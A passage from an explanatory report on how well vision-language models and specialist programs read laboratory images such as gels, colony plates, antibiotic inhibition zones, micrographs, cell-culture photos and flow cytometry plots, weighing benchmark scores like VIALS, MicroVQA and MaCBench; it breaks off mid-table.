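The program also had trouble with gels from another laboratory whose bands were unusually sharp, possibly because it misclassified them as the edges of the gel or the wells. Another short round of training with 20 new images largely fixed this. The retrained version then did well on 25 images from five outside researchers, with a Dice coefficient above 0.8 after an adjustment for extreme pixel values. Most of these images showed a type of gel that was rare in the training data, and some showed protein samples, which the training data lacked. Specialist software can therefore fail on images that a person would find easier than usual, but a laboratory may be able to correct this by supplying a few labelled images of its own.

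The University of Edinburgh, where researchers developed GelGenie, announced that the tool's measurements of amount "matched or surpassed" those of conventional tools. "Matched" is the safer claim, because in the ladder test, outlines drawn by hand gave the same accuracy as GelAnalyzer, a popular free program, once GelAnalyzer had corrected for background. When Aquilina and colleagues used GelGenie to re-analyse gels from published studies, most results agreed with the originals, but the team had to correct some faint bands by hand.

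GelGenie's results can't be compared directly with the 30.4 percent on VIALS because the tasks differ. GelGenie's basic output is a map of bands and their brightness. Estimating a fragment's length takes a further step that identifies the lanes and compares distances with a ladder, and a scientist still has to interpret the result. A vision-language model attempts all of this at once. Still, GelGenie shows that a small program can find bands. It takes up 57 megabytes and processes a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image in a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

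### Colonies on a plate

A sample usually holds far too many bacteria to count, so scientists dilute it before spreading it on a plate and then work back from the number of colonies. Liu and Weber (2026), in *AgentCount*, give the standard formula for colony-forming units (CFU), the number of cells or clumps able to grow into a colony:

CFU per mL = N / (d × V)

where N is the number of colonies, d the dilution and V the volume spread on the plate in millilitres. Suppose a student dilutes a culture of harmless bacteria 1:100,000, spreads 0.1 mL and counts 150 colonies. The culture held 150 / (0.00001 × 0.1), or 1.5 × 10⁸ per mL.

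If a model counts 149 colonies on a plate that has 150, the result is 1.49 × 10⁸ instead of 1.5 × 10⁸. This 0.7 percent error would not change any experiment. It is much smaller than the variation due to chance, because the number of bacteria that end up in 0.1 mL typically varies from plate to plate by about the square root of the count, which is 12 colonies here. Yet a test that requires an exact match marks 149 as wrong, the same score it gives to 120, which should fail because it puts the culture 20 percent too low.

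The largest errors may come from steps other than counting, such as reading the dilution on the label. If a model reads 1:100,000 as 1:10,000, the calculated concentration will be ten times too low even if the count is perfect.

Lau and colleagues don't report how many of their counting tasks allowed a range instead of an exact count, or how far off the wrong answers were, so we can't tell from the 21.7 percent figure whether models usually come close or miss badly. In the one counting error they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Sol had to count the cells outlined in green that lay completely inside an image and ignore any that touched the edge. It correctly left out two at the edge but found only five of the six inside, a 17 percent error. These were cells with drawn outlines, not colonies on a plate, so neither faintness nor a lack of visible borders explains the mistake.

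Only one large study seems to have tested how well general-purpose models count colonies on culture plates, and its models date from 2024. In *Beyond Human Performance* (2026), Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues at the drug company GSK and the software company Databricks gave five models 1,152 photographs of plates from GSK's production sites and compared the counts with reference values. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the reference on 800 plates, or 69 percent. Mistral AI's Pixtral and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models matched it on 26 to 28 percent.

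GPT-4o's result is uncertain because the paper lists both 800 matches and 573 mismatches, which add up to more than the 1,152 plates. If the 573 is right, GPT-4o matched on only about 50 percent of the plates. Mandal and colleagues also don't define how close a count had to be to match, or report how many colonies the plates held. Plates from factory monitoring can be nearly empty, and a model that correctly counts two colonies may miscount a plate with 150.

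The same researchers trained a specialist detector on about 50,000 plate images, and it found about 99 percent of colonies. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 69 percent, because it counts individual colonies rather than plates. On a plate of 150 colonies, a detector that finds 99 percent of them and reports a few false ones will often fail to match the exact count too.

In GSK's system, the detector and GPT-4o separately count the colonies on each plate. If the counts agree to within 5 percent, the software records the result, and otherwise a person checks the plate. Mandal and colleagues report that 85 percent of samples passed without a human check. But GPT-4o matches the reference on at most 69 percent of plates, so it should not agree with a nearly perfect detector on 85 percent unless the two figures come from different plates or use different tolerances. The design is still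 sensible, because even a mediocre second reader is useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

A general model also screens out bad photographs before the count. According to the paper's table, on 451 images GPT-4o accepted 95 percent of the usable plates and caught 70 percent of the unusable ones. A compressed Qwen2 model accepted 76 percent of the usable plates and caught 99 percent of the unusable ones. GSK chose the Qwen model, which makes sense when a wrongly rejected plate takes a few minutes of someone's time and a wrongly accepted one could lead to a bad count.

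**Specialist counters.** Liu and Weber's AgentCount counts colonies with a segmentation model, SAM 3, and ordinary code instead of a vision-language model. SAM 3 outlines every object that fits a written description such as "discrete circular colonies". The code then removes duplicates and shapes that can't be colonies, counts the rest and applies the formula. AgentCount uses a language model only to draft the report.

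The program follows the usual convention that a plate is countable if it has 30 to 300 colonies. Below 30, chance affects the result too much, and above 300, the colonies merge. Liu and Weber tested the program on 57 plates that they had also counted by hand. It correctly classified 49 of them (86 percent) as having too few colonies, a countable number or too many. For the 29 plates it correctly classified as countable, 26 counts were within 10 percent of the human count, and the average error was 4.3 colonies, or 4.7 percent.

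Those figures slightly overstate the program's accuracy, because they leave out the plates that it sorted wrongly. It accepted four of the ten overcrowded plates as countable. A user would have received a normal-looking number for each, without knowing that the true count was above 300. In all, the program called 35 plates countable, and only 26 of those counts are known to be within 10 percent. Liu and Weber also point out that all 29 results were within 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, a common standard in food microbiology. That standard is generous, since a plate with 150 colonies could pass with a count of 48.

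A model with an average error of 4.3 colonies would be accurate enough for much routine work but would fail almost every exact-match question about a full plate, so the low VIALS score does not prove that the models' counts are useless. Liu and Weber have released their plate images and manual counts, so anyone could test current models on the same images and measure the percentage error.

Crowding is a problem for older specialist programs too. In *MCount*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a counter for merged colonies and tested it on 960 images of *E. coli*. Its average error was 4 percent, compared with 17, 34 and 50 percent for three older programs on the same images. The researchers assembled the image set themselves, which may favour their method, but a range this wide shows how much the choice of software matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis* (2026),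 a review of the field, warns that good results in one laboratory's workflow may not carry over to another's. General models probably also do worse on crowded plates, since Shi, Gan and Jiang found that they detect a smaller share of objects as the number rises.

### Zones around antibiotic discs

In a disc-diffusion test, a scientist spreads bacteria evenly over a plate and lays paper discs on it, each loaded with an antibiotic. The drug seeps outward and leaves a clear circle where it stops the bacteria from growing. The scientist measures the diameter of this inhibition zone, including the disc, and compares it with published limits to decide whether the bacteria are susceptible or resistant to the drug.

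Measuring an inhibition zone in a photograph requires a scale, which can be set from the disc because its diameter is known. In *Effects of Tranexamic Acid in Combination with Teicoplanin Against Staphylococcus isolates* (2026), the researchers photographed plates with a smartphone camera held perpendicular to the plate, set the scale from the 6 mm disc, and measured the zone along a line through the disc's centre. Where necessary, they averaged two measurements taken at right angles.

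Small measurement errors can change the result. Suppose a 6 mm disc is 60 pixels wide in the image, so each pixel represents 0.1 mm, and a zone 195 pixels wide has a diameter of 19.5 mm. If a reader measures the disc as 57 pixels wide, the zone's calculated diameter becomes 20.5 mm. With a limit of 20 mm (an invented figure), that three-pixel error changes the result from resistant to susceptible.

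Reading zones also depends on conventions, so a model could measure the most obvious circle accurately and still give the wrong diameter. The European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) sets standards for the method. Its *Reading guide* (2023) tells laboratories to read ordinary plates from the back against a dark background, but plates with added blood from the front with the lid off. If separate colonies grow inside a zone, the reader should check that the culture is pure and, if it is, take them into account in the measurement. *Proteus* bacteria spread across the plate in a thin film, which the reader should ignore.

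Specialist programs handle the task fairly well. One, described in *Automatic detection and quantification of antimicrobial inhibition zones using YOLO11n* (2026), put bacteria in the right category in 94.2 percent of cases. Its rate of the most dangerous kind of error, calling resistant bacteria susceptible, was 1.2 percent. The web app *Disc Diffusion Reader* produced measurements close to those of technicians in 89.5 percent of cases, according to its developers.

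There seems to be no published study in which a general model measured inhibition zones itself. VIALS includes at least one question about inhibition zones but gives no separate score for them. The closest study is *GPT-4-based AI agents* (Giske, Bressan and colleagues, 2024), which tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on disc-diffusion images of 225 bacterial samples, asking which resistance mechanisms were present. But every image came with a table of machine-measured zone diameters, so GPT-4 did not have to do the hardest visual step, measuring the zones.

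Giske and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without EUCAST's guidelines. Without them, it gave a usable interpretation for only 169 of 862 categories. It did much better with the guidelines, recognising 95.4 percent of the samples that had one common family of resistance enzymes, compared with 98.0 percent for human experts. But it also gave far more false positives, correctly identifying only 69.2 percent of the samples without the enzymes, compared with 99.1 percent for the experts. Three runs of the model gave the same answer in 81.9 percent of categories, while three experts agreed in 94.4 percent.

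Both versions received the same images and the same prompt, so the improvement most likely came from the written guidelines rather than from more accurate reading of the images. The researchers didn't test performance with the table alone, and the photographs may well have contributed little. In a later study, *A custom GPT-based model for the automated analysis and interpretation*, Sprockel Díaz, Sotomonte and Buitrago (2026) gave two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no images, only a list of the drugs to which each sample was susceptible or resistant. GPT-5 identified the type of resistance in 95.7 percent of 210 cases and Gemini in 91.9 percent. The cases and categories differ from those in the earlier study, so the scores don't measure progress between models. They do suggest that a user who measures the zones with a ruler and types in the results can expect a much more reliable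 answer than the evidence supports for a photograph alone.

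## How well do models read micrographs and photographs of cell cultures?

Current models identify the type of microscope used to take an image almost without error, but they do much worse on most other questions about micrographs. The best overall scores on the four most recent tests described below range from 37 to 65 percent, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

Questions about a micrograph fall into three groups: naming, description and inference. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that makes a cell's mitochondria, the structures that supply its energy, break into fragments. Recognising the mitochondria in the image is naming, and noticing that they are short pieces instead of long threads is description. Concluding that the drug upset the cell's calcium balance, which then triggered the fragmentation, is inference, and the same image would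 fit other explanations too.

µ-Bench, by Lozano and colleagues, dates from 2024 and now mainly shows where models started. MicroVQA consists of questions that biologists wrote about research images. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA++*, used a model to write a larger set of questions from published figures and their captions. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding*, built PlantMicro, which covers plant tissue and the fungi and worms that live on it. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MMBU*, tested the newest models, but micrographs are only part of their collection, which also includes medical scans.

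| Test | Size | Best model | Score | Guessing | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ-Bench, general naming | 17,235 images | GPT-4o | 62.7% | 18.3% | |
| µ-Bench, specific naming | from the same images | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 19.1% | |
| µ-Bench, reasoning | 121 questions, 54 images | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 17.0% | |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 questions, 255 image sets | GPT-5 | 59.4% | 22.0% | 50.3% |
| MicroVQA++ | 6,000 questions, 5,198 images | GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 25.0% | |
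| PlantMicro | 9,718 questions, 5,410 images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1% | 25.2% | |
| MMBU | about 25,000 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.3% | | |

A blank table cell means the main results don't include that figure. The PlantMicro score excludes counting and locating objects. The MicroVQA++ score is for models without extra training on the subject. The two commercial models in that comparison, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-VL-Flash, were both small, so the score shows little about what a leading model could do.

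### Naming what is in the image

Lozano and colleagues divide naming questions into two levels. General questions are about the field of science, the type of microscope or the stain, and the researchers consider them fairly easy even for non-biologists. Specific questions are about the type of cell, a structure inside it or the phase of cell division. GPT-4o was the best model on both levels in 2024, but it missed more than a third of the general questions.

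More recent models have little trouble recognising the type of microscope. Wei and colleagues gave six commercial models images from light, fluorescence and electron microscopes, with four options per question, and five of the six identified the microscope type more than 97 percent of the time. The table shows the best score on each of their naming tasks, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

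| What the model had to name | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging method | 99.7% | GPT-5 mini |
| Resin around the sample | 85.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Plant organ | 71.6% | GPT-5 mini |
| Field of biology | 63.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Stain or dye | 61.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Structure inside the cell | 56.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Host plant | 46.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Plant pathogen | 43.9% | GPT-5 mini |

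Scores are highest where the whole image gives the answer away. A fluorescence image has bright colours on black, and an electron micrograph is grey and finely textured. To name the host plant, a model has to know how the cell walls of one species differ from those of another. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's score on pathogens as 34.9 percent, but the results table lists that figure under host plants and gives 42.7 percent for pathogens.)

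Some of these questions may have no reliable answer. Wei and colleagues took the correct answers from each image's records, and two experts then checked that the answers fitted the images. But an image that fits its label can fit other labels equally well. They also note that a micrograph shows only a patch of tissue, without the shape of the plant. Their main results compare models with random guessing and not with botanists, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

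The score for resin, by contrast, is surprisingly high, because resin has subtle effects on an image's contrast and background. Resin is the material that holds a sample rigid while a scientist slices it. A model might score well by recognising the style of a particular source collection, if that collection used only one resin.

To find out why models fail, Wei and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning for 25 wrong answers on each task. They attributed most of these errors to a lack of knowledge, judging that the model had identified the visual features correctly but misinterpreted them. For example, it accurately described the oval shape of some fungal spores but called them worm eggs. In other cases it misread the image itself, as when it misidentified a stain's color as blue and named a blue dye.

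Wei and colleagues also tried supplying the missing knowledge. Before each question, their software found the most similar image in the benchmark and showed it to the model as a worked example. QwenVLM-7B, a small open model, rose from 52.0 to 68.6 percent, and LLaVA-13B from 37.2 to 57.8 percent. They conclude that models mainly lack specialist knowledge. That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could have copied the example's answer. The only restriction the researchers describe is that the example had to come from the same task, so it may often have come from the same source collection, or even the same specimen, as the image being tested.

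A laboratory could legitimately do the same by sending a labelled reference image of its own cells along with the new one, but this may not always help. GPT-5's score on picking out the right object among several boxes fell from 83.2 to 68.7 percent when it first received one worked example. Wei and colleagues suspect that models copy patterns from the example instead of looking at the new image. Telling models to reason step by step didn't reliably help either. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on plant organs from 66.9 to 79.0 percent but lowered its score on host plants from 46.8 to 35.3 percent.

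### Naming without answer options

Apart from the MMBU average, all the scores so far come from multiple-choice questions. To measure the effect of removing the answer options, D'Cunha and colleagues collected images from 410 public datasets and gave models each kind of task both with and without options. The models had to name what the whole image showed, name the contents of a marked region, or find an object and draw a box around it. The prompts stated the type of specimen, the imaging method and the stain, so the models didn't have to work out these easier details.

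| Model | Mean of all eight tasks | Whole image, with options | Whole image, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.3% | 58.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.5% | 46.9% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.4% | 55.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 53.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.1% | 53.3% | 27.2% |

Every model's score drops by 18 to 30 points when the answer options are removed. The last column is closer to what a biologist would see if she asked "What is this?" about her own micrograph, since she would give no options. Its scores may be too low for common cells and stains, because the collection includes many rare specimens and scans that she would never produce.

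Claude Sonnet 5 marked the open answers and could have favoured other Claude models. But Opus 5.5 also came first on all four multiple-choice tasks, where software checked its choices against the answer key.

The newer models are clearly better. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by nine points overall, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by six, although Astra did worse than Sol at naming whole images when given options. Models have therefore probably improved on PlantMicro and MicroVQA since the published results, which don't include the models of autumn 2026.

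In 2024 Lozano and colleagues found that models with extra training on biomedical images often did worse than general ones, and that training on one kind of microscopy could erase knowledge of others. In 2026 D'Cunha and colleagues found that only about half of the medical models they tested beat the general models they were built on. They tested open models small enough for a university to run, so the result may not hold for larger private ones.

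### Describing the state of a sample

A biologist usually knows what she has put under the microscope and wants to know whether it looks normal. MicroVQA's "expert visual understanding" questions come close to testing this judgment. For instance, a model may have to identify what is unusual about a cell's shape, or decide whether a faint feature is real or just noise in the image.

Burgess and colleagues recruited 12 experts, who each wrote about 90 questions and spent 30 to 40 minutes per question. The images came from the experts' own experiments, from image databases and from papers published since 2024. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 55.4 percent in this category, and human experts scored 52.7 percent. GPT-5 has since reached 63.3 percent, according to the leaderboard results that Li and colleagues reproduce.

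Three biomedical experts also examined 30 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taking at least 45 minutes over each, and sorted the errors by their main cause:

- misreading of the image, 50 percent
- missing knowledge, 30 percent
- overgeneralisation, 13 percent
- invented text or other faulty reasoning, 7 percent

In one case, the model mistook small dark objects in an electron micrograph for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. They were stress granules, clumps that form when a cell is under strain. Ribosomes are smaller, more regular and fainter. The researchers suggest that the model may have favoured ribosomes because papers on electron microscopy mention them so often. In a typical overgeneralisation, the model was asked how one nerve tumour compared with others in its risk of becoming malignant. It described that tumour correctly but did not compare it with the others.

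With only 30 answers, the true share of misreadings could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent, so they may not outnumber gaps in knowledge. Burgess and colleagues' own results only loosely support their second argument for blaming vision. They argue that the language part can't be what holds models back, because small and large versions of a model often share the same image encoder and the small versions scored almost as well. The small Qwen model did slightly better than the large one, but the small versions of Gemini, VILA and Llama scored 4, 6 and 12 points below the large ones.

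The conflict with PlantMicro, where most errors came from missing knowledge, may not be real. Naming a plant species from its cells takes specialist knowledge even with perfect perception, whereas deciding whether a feature is noise depends more on perception. The two teams also studied different models. And the two causes are hard to separate. A person who has never heard of stress granules will see "small dark dots", which could be a failure of perception or knowledge.

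Models did worst on the visual questions in MicroVQA++. GPT-4o mini scored 31.5 percent, only 6.5 points above guessing, compared with 48.5 percent on the corresponding category of MicroVQA. Li and colleagues found that models often looked at the wrong structure or colour channel, especially when compartments were small or overlapped. But the images come from papers, and some questions are more about the figure than the cells. One is about which plant structure a two-letter label in panel A marks, and another is about a graph. Models score low on such questions partly because they fail to find the right panel.

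### Inferring what an image means

On three benchmarks, models did about as well or better on inference than on description. Inference should be harder, because a reader who misjudges the state of a sample will usually draw the wrong conclusion from it. On µ-Bench, GPT-4o scored 62 percent on reasoning and 52 percent on specific naming. On MicroVQA, o3 scored 60.5 percent on choosing a hypothesis to explain the image and 61.5 percent on visual understanding. On MicroVQA++, GPT-4o mini scored 53.4 percent on the hypothesis questions and 31.5 percent on the visual ones.

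One explanation is that models pick the most plausible hypothesis from general knowledge of biology and make little use of the image. An option stating that a cancer drug slows the growth of cancer cells will often be correct whatever the micrograph shows. The reasoning questions on µ-Bench might also have favoured GPT-4o, because earlier OpenAI models helped write them. GPT-4V drafted the answers, which experts then reviewed, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong options. There are only 121 of these questions, and the stated uncertainty is nine points either way.

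Burgess and colleagues found early on that the wording of their questions could give away the answers. Experts wrote open questions with long answers, and a language model turned these into multiple choice. GPT-4o answered 93 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. Many wrong options were vaguer than the right one or implausible to anyone who knew some biology.

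The researchers rewrote these questions instead of discarding them. They first converted 50 questions by hand according to the rules for medical board exams, then tuned the instructions to the language model until its questions resembled those 50. This wasn't enough, because models still scored around 80 percent. So they built a program called RefineBot, which works in a loop:

1. A model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
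2. It then summarises the strategy it used, such as "this process doesn't happen inside a virus, so option B must be wrong".
3. A second model rewrites the question and the wrong options so that the strategy no longer works. In this example it would replace option B with a process that does happen inside a virus.
4. A third model checks that the meaning of the original question and answer has survived.
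5. The first model tries again, and the loop continues until it fails, the check fails or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

Finally, the expert who had written each question checked the new version and corrected it where necessary. The effect on scores was large.

| Model | Before RefineBot | After RefineBot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 51.7% |
| o1 | 81.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 51.1% |
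| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 46.8% |

The images and the underlying questions were the same in both columns. A score of 80 or 50 percent on such a test therefore depends heavily on how good the wrong options are, and neither number is the share of micrographs a model can interpret. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also score slightly lower than they should, because RefineBot used them to find weak spots in the questions.

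RefineBot stops revising a question once a model gets it wrong. The wrong answer shows that the question is hard for that model, but not that answering it requires the image. A more direct check is a blind baseline, which tests models without the images. D'Cunha and colleagues report one for the multiple-choice part of MMBU. Without images, five open models averaged 18.2 percent, close to the 18 percent expected from guessing. With images, the same models scored between 30 and 41 percent, so much of their accuracy depended on the images.

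Li and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions of their own and raised its MicroVQA score from 46.6 to 59.4 percent, level with GPT-5. The gain appeared only when the training questions were multiple choice. Training with free-text answers left the score at 42.4 percent, lower than before training, although Li and colleagues report that it made the model's descriptions more precise. Much of the 13-point gain therefore seems to have come from learning to choose between options.

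GPT-5 scored nine points higher than human experts on MicroVQA. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain that gap, since the uncertainty with 1,042 questions is about three points. However, Burgess and colleagues attribute the experts' low score to specialisation. The questions span 33 research areas, and someone who studies nerve cells may know little about the structure of viruses. GPT-5 therefore seems to do better than biologists working outside their own fields. This doesn't establish whether it does better than they do on the kind of images they produce every week, which is probably the comparison that matters to them.

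The newest models on the MicroVQA leaderboard do worst at proposing the next experiment, where GPT-5 scores 53.9 percent. That task includes suggesting technical fixes, such as how to reduce noise in an image. Biologists often look at a micrograph to decide what to do next.

### What a cell culture photograph shows

Many animal cells grow only when they can attach to a surface. Confluence is the share of that surface that the cells cover. At 30 percent confluence a microscope shows scattered cells with wide gaps between them, at 80 percent most cells touch their neighbours, and at 100 percent they form a continuous sheet. Scientists use confluence to decide when to move cells to a new dish, so a misreading mostly costs time. If a culture doubles its coverage every 24 hours and a model reads 40 percent as 55, the scientist will expect it to be ready about 11 hours too early:

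24 × log₂(55 / 40) ≈ 11 hours

Even a perfect reading of one image can be wrong about the culture as a whole. A circular view 2 mm across covers about 3 square millimetres, which is about 1/2,400 of the 7,500 square millimetres in a common type of flask. Cells often settle unevenly, so a scientist who photographs only the densest patch will get a misleading answer from any model or person who reads the image.

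Healthy attached cells lie flat, often in spindle or many-sided shapes. Under phase contrast, a method that makes living cells visible without a stain, a detaching cell looks small, round and bright, and it later floats away. This can mean that the nutrients have run out, that something in the medium is toxic or that the culture is contaminated with microbes. But healthy cells also round up briefly when they divide, and cells just moved to a new dish stay round until they settle. The image shows only that a cell is loosely attached, not why. A second photograph a few hours later may be more informative than a sharper first one, because dividing cells flatten again.

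Cloudy medium is just as ambiguous. Bacteria scatter light and turn fresh, clear medium milky, but so do yeast, debris from dead cells, and salts or proteins that have come out of solution. Many media also contain a dye that turns yellow in acid. Bacteria often produce acid, but so does a dense, healthy culture. A clean-looking photograph doesn't rule out contamination either, because mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria, usually leave the medium clear and are too small to recognise under an ordinary microscope.

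### Ten questions

The ten-question image pilot in *BioEVAL* includes a phase-contrast image of a culture that a scientist may use to start a larger production run. The correct option describes rounded or partly detached cells, uneven density and dark clumps, and concludes that the culture is unsuitable. It mentions stress and contamination as possible explanations without choosing between them, which is sensible for the reasons above. A model that picks this option has correctly described the culture's condition but hasn't identified the cause.

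The model may not have needed the image. According to the question, the picture shows attached cells near the end of their growth phase, which rules out the options that growth has barely begun and that the flask is empty. Of the remaining two, a good test-taker would pick the much longer, more detailed option over the one that describes the culture as uniformly healthy and ideal.

Kimi K2.5, the compact Qwen-3.5-9B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 each answered eight of the ten pilot questions correctly. This 80 percent is the best accuracy that BioEVAL reports for images, but ten questions are too few to establish much. The 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true accuracy runs from about 44 to 97 percent, and narrowing it to five points either way would take about 250 questions.

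The result does rule out pure guessing. With four options per question, a guesser would get eight or more right about once in 2,400 attempts. But a model whose true accuracy is 60 percent will manage it 17 percent of the time, and the best of several models is more likely still to have been lucky. If ten such models took the test and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 80 percent is

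1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent. Some very small models matched or beat much larger ones on the pilot, which also suggests that luck played a large part. Most of the pilot's questions concern gels, curves and other plots, so the 80 percent is hardly a measure of how well models read cultures in any case.

### Phone photographs and Gram stains

The tests above use better images than many laboratories produce. D'Cunha and colleagues accepted only datasets with sharp images in which the subject was clearly visible. A phone held to a microscope eyepiece produces a bright circle with dark edges, uneven light, some blur and colours that depend on the phone. A photograph of a flask on the bench adds reflections and shows no individual cells. Such imperfections probably matter, because Verma, Van and Wu found in *npj Computational Materials* that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of experts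 on microscope images, particularly when the images contained impurities, overlapping objects or irrelevant artifacts.

None of the tests above gives a separate headline score for phone photographs, confluence (how much of the dish the cells cover) or contaminated cultures. VIALS has some confluence questions but scores them together with counting. The evidence for this everyday use is therefore indirect, and figures such as 59 or 80 percent come from different tasks.

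The same gap affects Gram stains, which sort bacteria by the structure of their cell walls. The scientist applies a purple dye, rinses the slide with alcohol and adds a pink dye. Gram-positive bacteria keep the purple, while Gram-negative bacteria lose it and turn pink. The reader reports the cells' colour, shape and arrangement, such as "purple, round, in clusters".

The scientist knows which stain she used, but the colour of a Gram stain is harder to interpret because it depends on technique as well as on the bacteria. If she rinses for too long, Gram-positive cells turn pink. If she rinses too briefly or spreads the sample too thickly, Gram-negative cells stay purple. A phone's automatic colour correction can also shift the whole picture towards pink or purple. A careful reader would compare the cells with known bacteria of both types on the same slide, and a model can do that only if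 the photograph includes them.

The best score on PlantMicro's stain questions, 61.5 percent, doesn't show how well models interpret stained samples, because the questions are about which stain the scientist used. A laboratory that wants to rely on a model for Gram stains could test it on 50 of its own slides with known results. If the model got 45 right, its true accuracy on that laboratory's slides would probably lie between 78 and 97 percent, a more useful estimate than any published figure.

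## How well do models read flow cytometry plots, spectra and other instrument outputs?

Models read flow cytometry plots about as poorly as gels, even though instrument plots have printed axes and no glare. VIALS, by Lau and colleagues, includes 23 flow cytometry tasks. The best models, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, each answered 33.3 percent correctly. Models score much higher on spectra, up to 78.7 percent in one test, but that test used published figures and accepted approximate numbers. It is often better to send a model the measurements the instrument has already stored as numbers than a picture of them.

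### How to read a flow cytometry plot

A flow cytometer records several signals for each particle. Light scattered forwards is a rough guide to size, and light scattered sideways shows how grainy the inside is. Each fluorescent dye adds another signal. A dot plot shows two signals, one on each axis, so a sample with ten signals has 45 possible plots. Many axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

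The scientist draws her gates in a set order. She first removes debris, the small fragments at the low end of the size axis. Next she removes pairs of cells that passed the laser stuck together, and dead cells, which let in a dye that living cells keep out. She then sorts the remaining cells by type. Where two clusters overlap, she may run a control sample with every dye except the one in question, to see how far the background signal extends.

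The percentage beside a gate is usually a share of the cells in the previous gate, called the parent. If 30 percent of the living cells are T cells, a type of immune cell, and 20 percent of those T cells carry a certain marker, then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of the living cells are T cells with the marker. A model that reads "20%" correctly but takes it as a share of all living cells overstates the true share more than threefold.

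### Scores on flow cytometry

The VIALS tasks cover sequences of gates, density and contour plots, histograms, and overlays of control samples. Each model attempted every task three times, giving 69 answers per model.

| Model | Correct answers out of 69 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22 | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 27.5% |
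| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 14.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9 | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 7 | 10.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 6 | 8.7% |

Only four answers separate the first five models, so the table doesn't show that Kimi K3 is a better choice than Claude Opus 5. It does support ranking those five above the weakest models.

Eight of the ten models did better here than on counting, and Kimi K3 scored more than three times as high as it did on counting. One possible reason is that many cytometry plots have percentages printed beside the gates, so a model can sometimes read a number instead of estimating one. Lau and colleagues don't separate tasks with printed percentages from those without, so this is only a guess.

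### A boundary in the wrong place

In one published failure, Claude Opus 5 was asked where on the horizontal axis to draw a line between two clusters of viable cells, and was told that dead and dying cells were still in the data. The correct answer was 1.0M (a signal of one million units), where the plot has the fewest events between the two clusters. The model answered 100K, which is ten times too low. The plot does have a boundary there, but it separates debris from viable cells.

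In an invented example, a student records 10,000 events: 2,000 debris and dead cells below 100K, and 8,000 viable cells, of which 6,000 fall between 100K and 1.0M and 2,000 above 1.0M. She wants to know what share of the viable cells is in the right-hand cluster.

| Position of the line | Debris and dead cells removed? | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0M | Yes | 2,000 / 8,000 = 25% |
| 1.0M | No | 2,000 / 10,000 = 20% |
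| 100K | Yes | 8,000 / 8,000 = 100% |
| 100K | No | 8,000 / 10,000 = 80% |

A result of 100 percent would probably make her suspicious, since it leaves no cells in the other cluster. The 80 percent result looks ordinary, but it is more than three times too high.

The error can also hide a real effect or create a false one. If a treatment raises the right-hand cluster from 2,000 to 3,200 of the 8,000 viable cells, its true share goes from 25 to 40 percent, but with the line at 100K and the debris left in, both samples come out at 80 percent. If a different treatment only kills 2,000 cells, the same error lowers the figure to 60 percent, and the student may report a drop in a cell type when she has only measured cell death.

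Small errors in placing the line matter much less. If only 50 viable cells lie between 0.9M and 1.0M, a line at 0.9M gives 2,050 / 8,000, or 25.6 percent. VIALS would still mark 0.9M wrong unless the experts had set an acceptable range for that question. Claude's answer was too far off to fall within any sensible range.

### MaCBench

*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of outputs than flow cytometry, though none from routine biology. Its benchmark, MaCBench, has 1,153 questions, of which 779 are multiple choice and 374 need a numerical answer. The questions follow the course of a research project. Models extract data from tables, plots and drawings of molecules, then answer questions about equipment, safety and crystal structures, and finally interpret measurements.

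Some of the images come from patents. The researchers made most of the others by plotting data or by building and photographing laboratory setups. Several scientists reviewed each question, and every numerical answer has a tolerance range to allow for noise.

The original study tested four models from 2024, so its scores are now useful mainly for the pattern they show. The models did well when they had to recognise one thing and badly when they had to compare things or work out a spatial arrangement. The table gives the average of the four models. In X-ray diffraction, an instrument plots how strongly a sample scatters X-rays at each angle, and the pattern of peaks identifies the crystal.

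| Subject | Task done better | Average | Task done worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
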